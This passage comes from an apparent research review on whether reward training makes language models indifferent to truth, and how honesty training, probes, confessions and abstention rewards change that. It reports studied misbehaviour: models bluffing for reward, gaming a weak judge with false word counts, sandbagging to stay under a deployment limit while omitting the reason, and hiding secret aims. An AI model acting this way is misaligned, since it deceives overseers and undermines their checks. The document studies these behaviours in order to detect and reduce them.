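| 0.80 | 0%, 0% | 0% |
| 0.93 | 76%, 35% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 85%, 68%, 78%, 83% | 0%, 1%, 0%, 0% |
| 1.07 | 94%, 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

The checker and the lottery lead to different results just below the threshold. Bluffs earn more reward there at first, so attempts become rarer. Under the checker, the remaining attempts also become more successful, because only valid ones are rewarded. If p rises enough before attempts disappear, they start to earn more than bluffs and recall recovers. In the four checked runs at 0.95, p rose from 0.77 to 0.86 or 0.87, which took the ratio above 1. The lottery rewarded valid and invalid attempts alike, so it did not train the model to make better ones.

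A model could also appear to improve by attempting only the easy cases. Bottman and Oblomkov checked for this by measuring how well the starting model did on the same cases. By the end of the runs at 0.95, attempts were valid 12 percentage points more often than at the start. About 11 of those points came from improvement and 1 from the choice of cases.

With p = 0.7, b = 1 and r = 1.2, the success rate would have to pass 0.83 before the attempts died out. That seems unlikely, because the starting ratio is only 0.84. In the researchers' simulation of the Datalog model, recovery had a real chance but was not certain only between about 0.92 and 0.95. Before running a version with longer proofs, they recorded a prediction that each checked run at 0.92 would have a 4 to 13% chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs survived, and all three lottery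 runs collapsed.

A developer can avoid some of these collapses by raising the success rate first. On the longer proofs, the researchers began by rewarding only verdicts with valid support, which raised the success rate p from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to a reward that put the original model at pr/b = 0.92 and the improved one at 1.07. The improved model ended with a recall of 78 to 82%, compared with 20 to 47% for the original. The same reward can therefore lead a weaker model to bluff and a stronger one to make genuine attempts.

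### The early dip and the cost of overpaying

The simple threshold considers only cases in which the unchecked verdict is false. Training also includes correct programs, on which "correct" is the right answer, and learning to say it there makes the model say it more often about buggy programs too. Bottman and Oblomkov allow for this with a fuller condition for recall to rise at a given step:

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c) / (W_t × b).

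Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted toward programs about which the model is undecided. W_t and W_o measure how undecided the model is about buggy and correct programs, respectively. Each program adds h(1 − h), where h is the probability that the model says "buggy", so it adds 0.25 when h is 0.5 and almost nothing when h is near 0 or 1. On a correct program, c is the reward for saying "correct" minus the reward for saying "buggy". The coupling s is how far training on correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, compared with training on other buggy programs.

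For the two code models, κ was close to 1 at the start, so recall would rise from the first step only if pr/b was above about 2.1. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen model's recall fell from 66% to 0% by step 30, then climbed back to 39% by step 100. Once a model's verdicts on correct programs have settled, W_o and κ shrink, and whether recall rises or falls then depends on whether pr/b is above or below 1. The dip was much shallower on Datalog, where recall at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 dropped from 99% to between 84% and 94% before recovering.

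Removing the correct programs from training eliminated the dip in recall. In the one run without them, recall was 92% after 10 steps, compared with 26% when they were included. But by step 30 the model called every program buggy.

The measured values of s were between 0.89 and 1.03, so training on one kind of case moved the verdict on both kinds by nearly the same amount. In signal detection terms, this is a change in the response criterion, c. The results of rewarding the verdict "buggy" too heavily fit this description. In the table, H is the share of buggy programs called buggy, and F is the share of correct programs called buggy. The researchers published these percentages, and d′ and c are calculated from them here.

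| Model | Stage | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen coder, 3B | Before reward training | 66% | 20% | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Qwen coder, 3B | After, pr/b = 2 | 74% | 21% | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Qwen coder, 3B | After, pr/b = 3 | 93% | 55% | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Before reward training | 65% | 26% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | After, pr/b = 2 | 66% | 22% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | After, pr/b = 3 | 87% | 48% | 1.2 | −0.5 |

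At a ratio of 3, both models found far more bugs but also wrongly reported bugs in about half of the correct programs. Their sensitivity was almost the same as at a ratio of 2. Anyone who looked only at recall would have concluded that the higher reward had made the models much more honest. Bottman and Oblomkov had predicted from the couplings that the harm would begin at a ratio of about 2.2. The results fit that prediction, although each model had only one run at each ratio.

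### A probe fitted before training

A model that calls every goal derivable may still encode which goals are not. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a logistic probe to the starting Datalog model's activations and applied it unchanged to the trained models. The probe read layer 27 at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered, and was 99% accurate on the starting model. Each underivable case was a copy of a derivable one with a single term changed in one rule, so the probe could not rely on length or the number of rules.

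The probe classified a case as derivable if its score was above 0. In the ten models that had collapsed, derivable cases had average scores of 22 to 27 and underivable ones 2 to 13. The two groups remained well separated, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99. But both averages were now above the cutoff, and the probe called 55 to 98% of underivable cases derivable. In models that ended with high recall, the average for underivable cases was between −9 and −18, and the probe was still 91 to 99.6% accurate with its original cutoff.

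Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that a collapsed model "stops reporting the truth but still represents it", and the AUROCs support this. A direction found before training still ranked nearly every derivable case above nearly every underivable one, with a best AUROC at layer 25 of at least 0.99 for each collapsed model. If training had made the model believe every goal derivable, in the same way and to the same degree, the two groups would have been mixed together. The distinction was also intact at the end of the runs in which recall fell very low and then recovered.

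The probe's original cutoff supports a different interpretation, that training changed the verdict the model represents. Before training, a score above 0 meant that the model encoded "derivable". If that still holds after training, a collapsed model encodes "derivable" for most underivable goals and its output matches, so its false claims would mostly be honest errors. A high AUROC can't rule this out, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 20 to every score would leave the AUROC unchanged but could turn every "underivable" reading into "derivable".

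The probe may also have measured which answer the model was leaning towards, rather than what it believed. The starting model gave the right verdict on 99% of underivable goals, so the truth and the coming answer had the same label for those cases, as they did for the allies in Jayabahu's game. If training made the model lean towards "derivable" on every case, but less strongly on underivable ones, a probe that had learned to measure that leaning would produce the observed pattern. The shift in its readings would then reflect the change in response criterion just before the model answered. The activations would still contain information about which goals were underivable.

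Models that had only partly collapsed give some evidence that the probe's readings do not simply match the model's answers. One such model reported only 35% of underivable goals correctly, while the probe, with its original cutoff, classified about 87% of all cases correctly. If half of those cases were underivable, the probe must have classified at least 74% of them correctly, so the model's answers had changed more than the probe's readings. This favours the view that reporting changed first, although a probe that read which answer the model was leaning towards, with a slightly different cutoff, could show the same gap.

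The choice between the two interpretations affects which false claims count as lies. Suppose a collapsed model calls 100 underivable goals derivable, and the original cutoff also classifies 98 of them as derivable. By that cutoff, the model made 98 honest errors and contradicted its belief twice. If the researcher moves the cutoff between the two groups, nearly all 100 claims contradict the model's belief.

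The model answers "derivable" 100% of the time whether the probe reads "derivable" or "underivable", so the measure of dependence, H − F, is zero with either cutoff. The evidence that these models' claims became indifferent to the truth is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the models represented the truth but did not report it.

Bottman and Oblomkov read the activations but didn't alter them. Steering a collapsed model along the probe's direction would show whether its verdict still depends on that information. Another test would be to give the model a task in which bluffing earns no reward, such as naming an extra fact that would make the goal derivable. A model that still treated the goal as underivable should be able to name one.

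The models in these experiments had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and most runs lasted at most 200 training steps. The probe results come only from the synthetic Datalog task, using a linear probe that read a single position. On the version with longer proofs, the probe was only 90% accurate to begin with, and its AUROCs in the six collapsed models were 0.90 to 0.95. Much larger models might encode the verdict differently, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

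### Whether RLVR changes the representation

Ordinary RLVR, which rewards only correct final answers, may leave a model's internal distinctions mostly unchanged. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined 13 saved versions of OLMo 2 1B as it trained on grade-school mathematics. The share of problems it solved on the first try rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The share it solved at least once in 256 tries was already 94.5% and rose to 96.9%. Training seems mainly to have raised the probability of solutions the model could already produce.

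Bangera and Gupta planted mistakes in solutions the model had got right, for instance by adding 3 to a number in an early step, and trained probes to detect the mistakes from the model's internal representations. The AUROC for that kind of mistake stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 across all 13 versions of the model, and the AUROC for two other kinds varied just as little. To check that the method could detect a change in the model, they also trained probes to tell early versions from late ones. These reached 0.93 at the final answer but were close to guessing at the reasoning steps.

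This result is compatible with both interpretations of the Datalog collapse, because Bangera and Gupta trained new probes for each version of the model. A new probe learns a new cutoff, so its accuracy would not show that the old cutoff had stopped working. New probes on the collapsed Datalog models were also 97 to 99% accurate. Detecting a planted arithmetic error also differs from representing whether a claim is true, and bluffing did not guarantee this model any reward. The earliest version Bangera and Gupta examined had already been trained for 200 steps, so they would have missed any earlier change.

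*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) likewise found most of the change near the output. It followed a fixed set of internal features during training, and the largest change in any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 and 0.060 at layer 27. These features had no particular connection with truth, but the pattern suggests that researchers should probe several layers before concluding that training changed what a model represents.

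Training can also keep a distinction while changing the direction that represents it. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a public version trained with GRPO. Probes fitted to each model separated reasoning problems from factual questions perfectly, but the two models' probe directions had an average cosine of only 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees. The perfect scores mean little by themselves, because a classifier that saw only the words reached an AUROC of 0.99. Ordinary cosines can also exaggerate differences between probes, as Ying and colleagues showed for truth directions. Still, a probe fitted before training might fail on a model that has kept the information.

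The table shows how to interpret a fixed probe and a refitted one together.

| Fixed probe: AUROC | Fixed probe: original cutoff | Refitted probe | Likely change in the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Still accurate | Accurate | Little change along this direction |
| High | Inaccurate | Accurate | Readings shifted, but their order survived |
| Low | Inaccurate | Accurate | The distinction moved to another direction |
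| Low | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The distinction is lost, or no longer readable there |

The collapsed Datalog models belong in the second row. Their fixed-probe results are more informative than the refitted probe's accuracy alone because they show that the old direction still encoded the distinction. Researchers should keep such probes out of the reward, because a model rewarded for satisfying a detector may learn to evade it.

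Studies of the full training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which combines worked examples with rewards, seem to reach conflicting conclusions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that the truth direction in Llama 3.1 8B changed little during this training. Probes trained on the original model's activations were about as accurate at classifying statements from the assistant's activations as probes trained on the assistant itself.

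Ying and colleagues found that the same kind of training made models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on ordinary truths, such as facts and definitions, detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the assistant versions. Qwen models showed a similar decline.

Both findings can be right because they concern different claims. Training may preserve the direction for plain statements while changing the activations behind an answer that defers to a user. Neither study separates the effect of rewards from that of the worked examples. But a researcher who validates a fixed probe only on plain facts could find that it still works after training and miss that it has become worse at detecting the lies a model tells to agree with someone.

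## What training for honesty changes

Developers can also train a model specifically to be honest. If this training reduces indifference to truth, the model's claims should follow its beliefs more closely, even when the beliefs are wrong, the task is unfamiliar or a falsehood would bring a reward. If the training only teaches the model more correct answers, the improvement should disappear when researchers compare models with equally accurate beliefs.

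Suppose a model is given a list of statements, half true and half false, and has correct beliefs about 80% of them. It says what it believes 80% of the time, whether or not the belief is correct. So its claims are correct 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Either of two very different kinds of training would raise that figure to 77%.

| Model | Beliefs correct | Says what it believes | Claims correct | Claims correct where the belief is wrong |
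|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 80% | 68% | 20% |
| After learning more facts | 95% | 80% | 77% | 20% |
| After becoming more honest | 80% | 95% | 77% | 5% |

The accuracy of claims across the whole list can't distinguish the two trained models. They differ where the model holds false beliefs, because a more honest model states those beliefs more reliably. A successful honesty method should therefore make some answers less accurate.

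Rewarding true answers, the obvious way to train for honesty, works against it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable, and a reward for truth penalises that answer whenever the model is mistaken. The paper warns that a model trained this way may still behave dishonestly in situations unlike those in its training.

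### Learning to admit false answers

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested most directly whether honesty training should match the model's beliefs or the facts. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with a method they call self-report fine-tuning. The training data consist of 770 short conversations, two for each of 385 school-level questions. The assistant answers the question correctly in one conversation and wrongly in the other. For example, when the user asks for the term for the death of cells through injury or disease, the right answer is "necrosis" and the wrong one is "apoptosis". The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant responds correctly in both conversations. The model was trained on both of the assistant's replies in each conversation, so it learned to give wrong answers and then to admit them.

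The researchers tested whether the honesty spread to unrelated tasks. They gave the model a secret aim in its instructions, told it to conceal the aim, and questioned it afterwards. The original GPT-4.1 denied having a secret aim. The trained version scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that is 1 when a model admits every real secret and never admits one it doesn't have. It falsely admitted to a secret at most 1% of the time. These figures imply that it admitted real secrets about 96 or 97% of the time.

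This is good evidence that the model's claims became more closely linked to its beliefs. The instructions stated the aim, so there is little doubt about what the model believed. Before training, it said "no secret aim" whether or not it had one, so the gap between the two rates was zero. After training, the gap was about 96 percentage points, on unfamiliar tasks and even though the model was instructed to lie. The model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of the aim, depending on the task, compared with none before.

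Under pressure, the trained model reported on its answers more honestly than before, but the answers themselves were less honest. On new school-level questions, it gave false answers 39% of the time, although it correctly reported whether an answer was true 96% of the time. It also pursued the secret aims as successfully as it had before training.

Disobedience may also explain part of the effect. When the developer's instructions conflicted with the user's, GPT-4.1 followed the developer's in 72% of cases before training and 61% afterwards. A model that disregards its instructions more often will also disregard an instruction to keep a secret more often. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely to be the main cause, and an 11-point drop looks too small to explain a 96-point rise. A test in which honesty doesn't require disobeying an instruction would show whether disobedience contributes.

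### Matching the belief or the fact

On school-level questions, GPT-4.1's beliefs are nearly always correct, so a report that matches the facts also matches the belief. To separate belief from fact, Li and colleagues chose questions from the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam that GPT-4.1 answered wrongly in all 10 trials, giving the same false answer at least 70% of the time. They took this as evidence that the model believed the false answer and disbelieved the correct one.

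They then built two training sets that differed only in what the assistant said when the user asked whether its answer was true.

| Assistant's answer | Report that matches the fact | Report that matches the belief |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | "Yes, it was true" | "No, it was false" |
| The model's usual false answer | "No, it was false" | "Yes, it was true" |

Training on reports that matched the facts mostly stopped honesty from spreading to the secret-aim tasks. Training on reports that matched the model's beliefs restored much of that spread, even though every one of those reports was factually wrong.

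The reports in the effective training set contained no correct answers, so more correct answers can't explain this result. A difference in how hard the rules were to learn can't explain it either, because each set is the exact reverse of the other. The fact-matched set trained the model to contradict its beliefs.

The selection rule is still an imperfect test of belief. An answer that the model gives 10% of the time has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten trials (0.9¹⁰), so the model may have given the correct answer some weight on some questions. A model can also repeat a wrong answer because of a consistent slip in its reasoning, and might recognise the correct answer when shown it. Either problem would reduce the difference between the two sets, and might explain why the belief-matched reports did not restore the full effect.

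Honesty also spread less when the researchers introduced random errors by reversing 10% of the reports in the original training set. A developer who labels a model's admissions from an answer key would introduce errors of this kind wherever the model is sincerely mistaken.

### Training on mistakes the model did not make

Training on the admissions alone was not enough. When Li and colleagues inserted the wrong answers into the conversation and trained the model only on the second reply, it admitted to secret aims much less often on two tasks and revealed no details on any task. Adding an instruction to give a false answer partly restored the effect.

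Rewarding correct admissions hardly changed GPT-4.1, probably because it already judged inserted answers correctly 99% of the time before training. After training on the wrong answers alone, without any admissions, its reports were right only 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Teaching the model to give false answers had made it less honest about them, which left room for training on admissions to improve its reports.

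This method makes a model more candid but less reliable. In a 2026 follow-up, *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid the loss of reliability by using mistakes that GPT-4.1 already made. They asked it each question ten times and kept the questions it answered correctly 40 to 80% of the time. They then compiled one training set in which the model admitted to wrong answers it had actually given, and another that used wrong options it had never chosen.

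| Measure | Model's own mistakes | Wrong answers it never gave |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to questions the original model got right | 11% | 48% |
| Admissions of wrong answers minus false admissions, under instructions to conceal mistakes | 5 points | 48 points |

Training on the model's own mistakes did little damage, since the original model got up to 9% of the same questions wrong. But it left the model about as dishonest under pressure as before. The difference between the two methods was even larger on the secret-aim tasks.

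The two studies seem to contradict each other because they use the same terms in opposite ways. Li and colleagues call a wrong answer "on-policy" if training teaches the model to produce it, while Chaurasia and colleagues call the same answer "off-policy" because the original model would not have given it. In both studies, honesty spread when the model learned to say things it did not believe and then to admit they were false.

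Chaurasia and colleagues also tested whether the strength of the model's belief in its mistakes matters. They compared two sets of wrong answers, with average beliefs of 0.13 and 0.65, and honesty generalized equally poorly from both. The two sets could have failed for different reasons, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that belief is unimportant. At 0.13, the model already doubted the answer and would probably have admitted the mistake without training. At 0.65, the training required it to reject an answer it believed, which is the fact-matched training that failed in the earlier study.

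That explanation is untested, and the comparison is small. The figure of 0.65 is also puzzling, because a model that answers a question correctly at least 40% of the time can't give any one wrong answer more than 60% of the time. This comparison must have used other questions or a different measure of belief. Both studies fine-tuned only GPT-4.1, whose activations outside researchers can't read, so neither could check the trained models' beliefs with a probe.

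### Confessions with a separate reward

OpenAI has tried to reward models for honesty separately from everything else. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a system message asks the model, after it has answered, for a report called a "confession". The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

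OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it doesn't show how often the model confessed after a violation. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, it failed to confess to 22% of its violations, but if it misbehaved in 80%, it failed to confess to only 5.5%.

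One experiment deliberately used a weak judge. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. Because the judge counted poorly, the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its real length. As training went on, the judge missed more of these violations. The judge also scored the confessions, yet the model confessed more often, until it admitted nearly every violation.

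Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the difference in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* by comparing expected rewards. If a false confession fools the judge half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average when the judge accepts it more than half the time. That is likely for word counts, because checking one sentence that the model has pointed out is easier than finding the fault. Bottman and Oblomkov made the same comparison between a bluff and a genuine attempt. The comparison also suggests that confessions could fail when the truth is hard to demonstrate and a false account is easy to believe.

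The model's letter contained false word counts even when the model confessed. Confession training makes the claims in the confession more honest but doesn't change those in the original answer, so OpenAI presents confessions as a way to detect misbehaviour rather than prevent it.

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, it became more likely to state that it had broken an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. Its confessions changed little when it had behaved well. If the model had become readier to confess without becoming more honest, false confessions would have increased too, so the training seems to have improved sensitivity and not just moved the response criterion.

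Sensitivity can improve because the model reports its beliefs more faithfully or because it checks its work more carefully and forms more accurate beliefs. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as a model not realising that it had made a mistake. If the untrained model's failures also came from confusion, the training had little concealment to remove and mostly made the model's beliefs about its own conduct more accurate. Measuring those beliefs separately, for example by asking the model in a new conversation to count the words in a sentence, would distinguish the two explanations.

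Barak and colleagues report, however, that confessions became worse in one test, where a model could deliberately underperform to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. In most of the failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit. This resembles paltering, since each statement is true but the model omits its reason, which is what matters.

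### A separate reviewer inside the model

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the main answers unchanged, and its design guarantees this. The method trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers a user, then switched on for the same model to review the answer in the role of an honest critic.

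The method was tested on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in a reward system and to deny doing so. For example, the system preferred answers that mention countries' populations in parentheses. Half of the answers reviewed showed such a quirk.

| Reviewer | Affected answers detected | Clean answers cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
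| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The trained model, with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

Converted to d′, which measures detection separately from readiness to accuse, the percentages come to about 3.5 with the adapter and 2.0 for the ordinary Llama, which had never learned the quirks. The adapter therefore did not simply make the model quicker to accuse. The written reviews also often named the particular quirk, although none of the quirks appeared in the adapter's training examples. The model must therefore have used knowledge from its earlier training that it otherwise denied having.

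It is less clear that the reviewer reads the state the model was in when it answered. In the most accurate version, the adapter is active while the model rereads the whole conversation, which changes the activations. A version that kept the original activations for the answer was only 85 to 87% accurate overall. Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and reported the best of several review prompts, so small differences between versions mean little.

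### Models built to lie

In a November 2025 study, Anthropic compared several ways of making models honest, using what its *Alignment Science Blog* describes as a diverse set of dishonest models. According to a published summary, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, general fine-tuning for honesty raised the honesty rate from 27% to 65% across five settings. When researchers separately asked the models whether their statements were lies, the answers distinguished lies from honest statements with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88.

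What the rise means depends on what the models believed. If they still believed the truth and were concealing it, the training reduced lying. If they produced the false statements by reflex, without drawing on any belief, and the training made them draw on one, it reduced indifference. If earlier training had made them believe the falsehoods, their statements were already honest, and the new training only corrected their beliefs. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that most such purpose-built models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about, so a higher honesty rate in these models doesn't show which of the three happened.

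The models could identify their own lies, which favours the first two explanations, since a model that believed a falsehood should have defended it. But a model could also recognise a false statement by comparing it with widely known facts that it hadn't consulted when it made the statement.

### Prompts, activations and weights

Ren and colleagues tried two simpler methods on MASK, which compares a model's answers under pressure with its neutral answers. One was an extra instruction to be honest and truthful. The other, representation training, changes the model's activations. For each training example, it runs the model with an honest prompt and a dishonest one and subtracts the activations:

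v = activations(honest prompt) − activations(dishonest prompt).

It then trains an adapter in the earlier layers until the later layers, given the ordinary prompt, produce something close to

original activations + αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. The answers in the training data play no part in this target, so the method has no direct way to teach new facts.

| Method | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
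|---|---|---|
| Honesty instruction | +12.2 points | +8.8 points |
| Representation training | +6.6 points | +13.1 points |

These are changes in MASK's honesty score, which counts evasions as not lying. If an instruction changed 12 of 100 answers from lies to evasions, the score would rise by 12 points with no more honest answers than before. Reporting the number of honest answers before and after would show whether this had happened.

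*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reported larger gains on a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B. Three kinds of steering raised its MASK honesty score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest when the model had learned the relevant fact or the prompt supplied it, and smaller when the task was to supply statistics. We would expect this if steering helps a model use beliefs it already has, because a model may have no belief about a statistic it invents.

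Removing weights can also reduce lying. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) compares several methods on 100 questions, each asked with three differently worded instructions to lie. The original Llama model made clear false claims 68.4% of the time. An honesty prompt lowered this to 55.7%, the best of fifteen steering settings to 32.4%, and the weight edit to 8.3%. Removing random weights of similar size lowered the rate only to 66.5%. The edit also raised correct answers from 32% to 92%.

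A model that lies when instructed may be using its beliefs to choose a false answer, so its claims may already depend on them. Turning those lies into true answers reverses the direction of that dependence but doesn't necessarily strengthen it. The study's other tests also suggest that the edit may suppress false statements of any kind, not just lies. The researchers used examples of falsehoods to choose which weights to edit. Across five models, edits based on examples framed as fiction reduced lying by 22 points on average and those based on examples framed as mistakes by 18, compared with 14 for examples of ordered lies. Testing the edited model on questions where it has a false belief would show whether its claims now follow its beliefs.

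None of these experiments used prompts that favoured the truth, so a model that had only learned to resist whatever the prompt favours would also seem more honest.

### Rewards for abstaining

Another approach is to reward a model for saying "I don't know" when it is unsure. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, under the kind of penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose, answering raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 75% confident. To see what such a reward could change, suppose a well-calibrated model answers 400 questions, 100 each at 95%, 80%, 60% and 40% confidence.

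| What the model does | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Wrong answers among those given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 275 | 125 | 0 | 31% |
| Answers when more than 75% confident | 175 | 25 | 200 | 12.5% |
| Answers half the questions at random | about 138 | about 62 | 200 | 31% |

The cautious model in the middle row has the same beliefs as the one that answers everything, and would choose the same answer to each question. But it now uses a 75% confidence threshold to decide whether to answer. This makes it less indifferent to truth, though only in that decision. Raising the threshold to 90% would only make the model more cautious.

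The random model in the bottom row makes half as many errors as before but is no more sensitive to the truth. Counting errors or abstentions would make it look better. Researchers need to compare how often a model abstains at high and low confidence, with confidence measured before training. The heavily penalised model in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment would fail this comparison, because it abstained even on problems it had always solved.

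Abstention rewards also can't correct a confident false belief. A model that is 95% sure of a falsehood will still state it. This is the right result for honesty, but it limits how many errors the method can remove.

### Rewards for stated confidence

Damani and colleagues instead have the model state its confidence along with its answer, and reward both. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

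R = y − (q − y)².

The squared term is known as the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²,

which is highest when q equals p. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 60%, but only 0.20 if it claims to be certain. At the best q, the average reward is p². It still pays to choose the answer most likely to be right, so the reward gives the model no reason to choose a worse answer in order to predict its failure.

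The reward also favours confidence that varies with the question. A model that is right 70% of the time could state 70% for every answer and receive an average reward of 0.49. If it can tell that half its answers are 95% likely to be right and the other half 45%, stating those figures raises the average to about 0.55. Both strategies are perfectly calibrated by the ordinary measure, but only the second requires the model to distinguish answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely.

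This encourages the model to base its stated confidence on what it encodes. It doesn't do the same for the answer, which the model can word as plainly at 45% confidence as at 95%. The reward also compares q with the facts, not with the model's belief. A model might learn that its answers on some subject are usually wrong and state a low q there, while still encoding each answer as true. Researchers could test for this by comparing q with the model's other behaviour, such as which bets or decisions it accepts on the same questions.

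### Measuring beliefs before and after training

A direct test would measure a model's beliefs before and after honesty training and compare its claims with both. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) measured beliefs before and after training, but the training taught falsehoods. It fine-tuned Qwen 3.6 27B on false statements that a model had been instructed to produce, with the instruction removed. A linear truth probe scored true and false versions of each fact before and after the fine-tuning. The difference between the two versions' scores after training shows how far the model still represented the true version as true.

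The models that kept more of the true belief also behaved worse in general, except that training on one fact, about Pluto, led to more misbehaviour than the surviving belief predicted. Practice in contradicting a belief seems to lead to other bad behaviour, which is roughly the reverse of self-report training, where practice in reporting a belief leads to other honest reports. In both cases, the effect of a training example depends on what the model believes about it as well as on whether it is true.

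The evidence is mixed. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning. This usually had nearly the same effects elsewhere as training on true reasoning, and even training on statements that contradicted what the models knew only weakly increased unrelated dishonesty.

A change in a probe's accuracy would not settle the question either. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fine-tuned five models on wrong answers and found that the AUROC of probes separating honest from dishonest conditions then rose by 0.16 to 0.28. The paper cautions that the probes may have detected traces of the fine-tuning itself. Honesty training could leave similar traces, and a probe fitted afterwards might become more accurate by detecting them, even if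 the model's representation of truth had not become stronger.

The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on invented documents would allow a cleaner test. One believed that cakes bake at 450°F. Researchers could give this model honesty training on unrelated subjects, check with questions and a probe that the false belief had survived, and then have a customer press the model to name a lower temperature. If the training had made its claims follow its beliefs, the model would keep saying 450°F. If it had only learned to produce answers that people accept as correct, it would be more likely to say 350°F.
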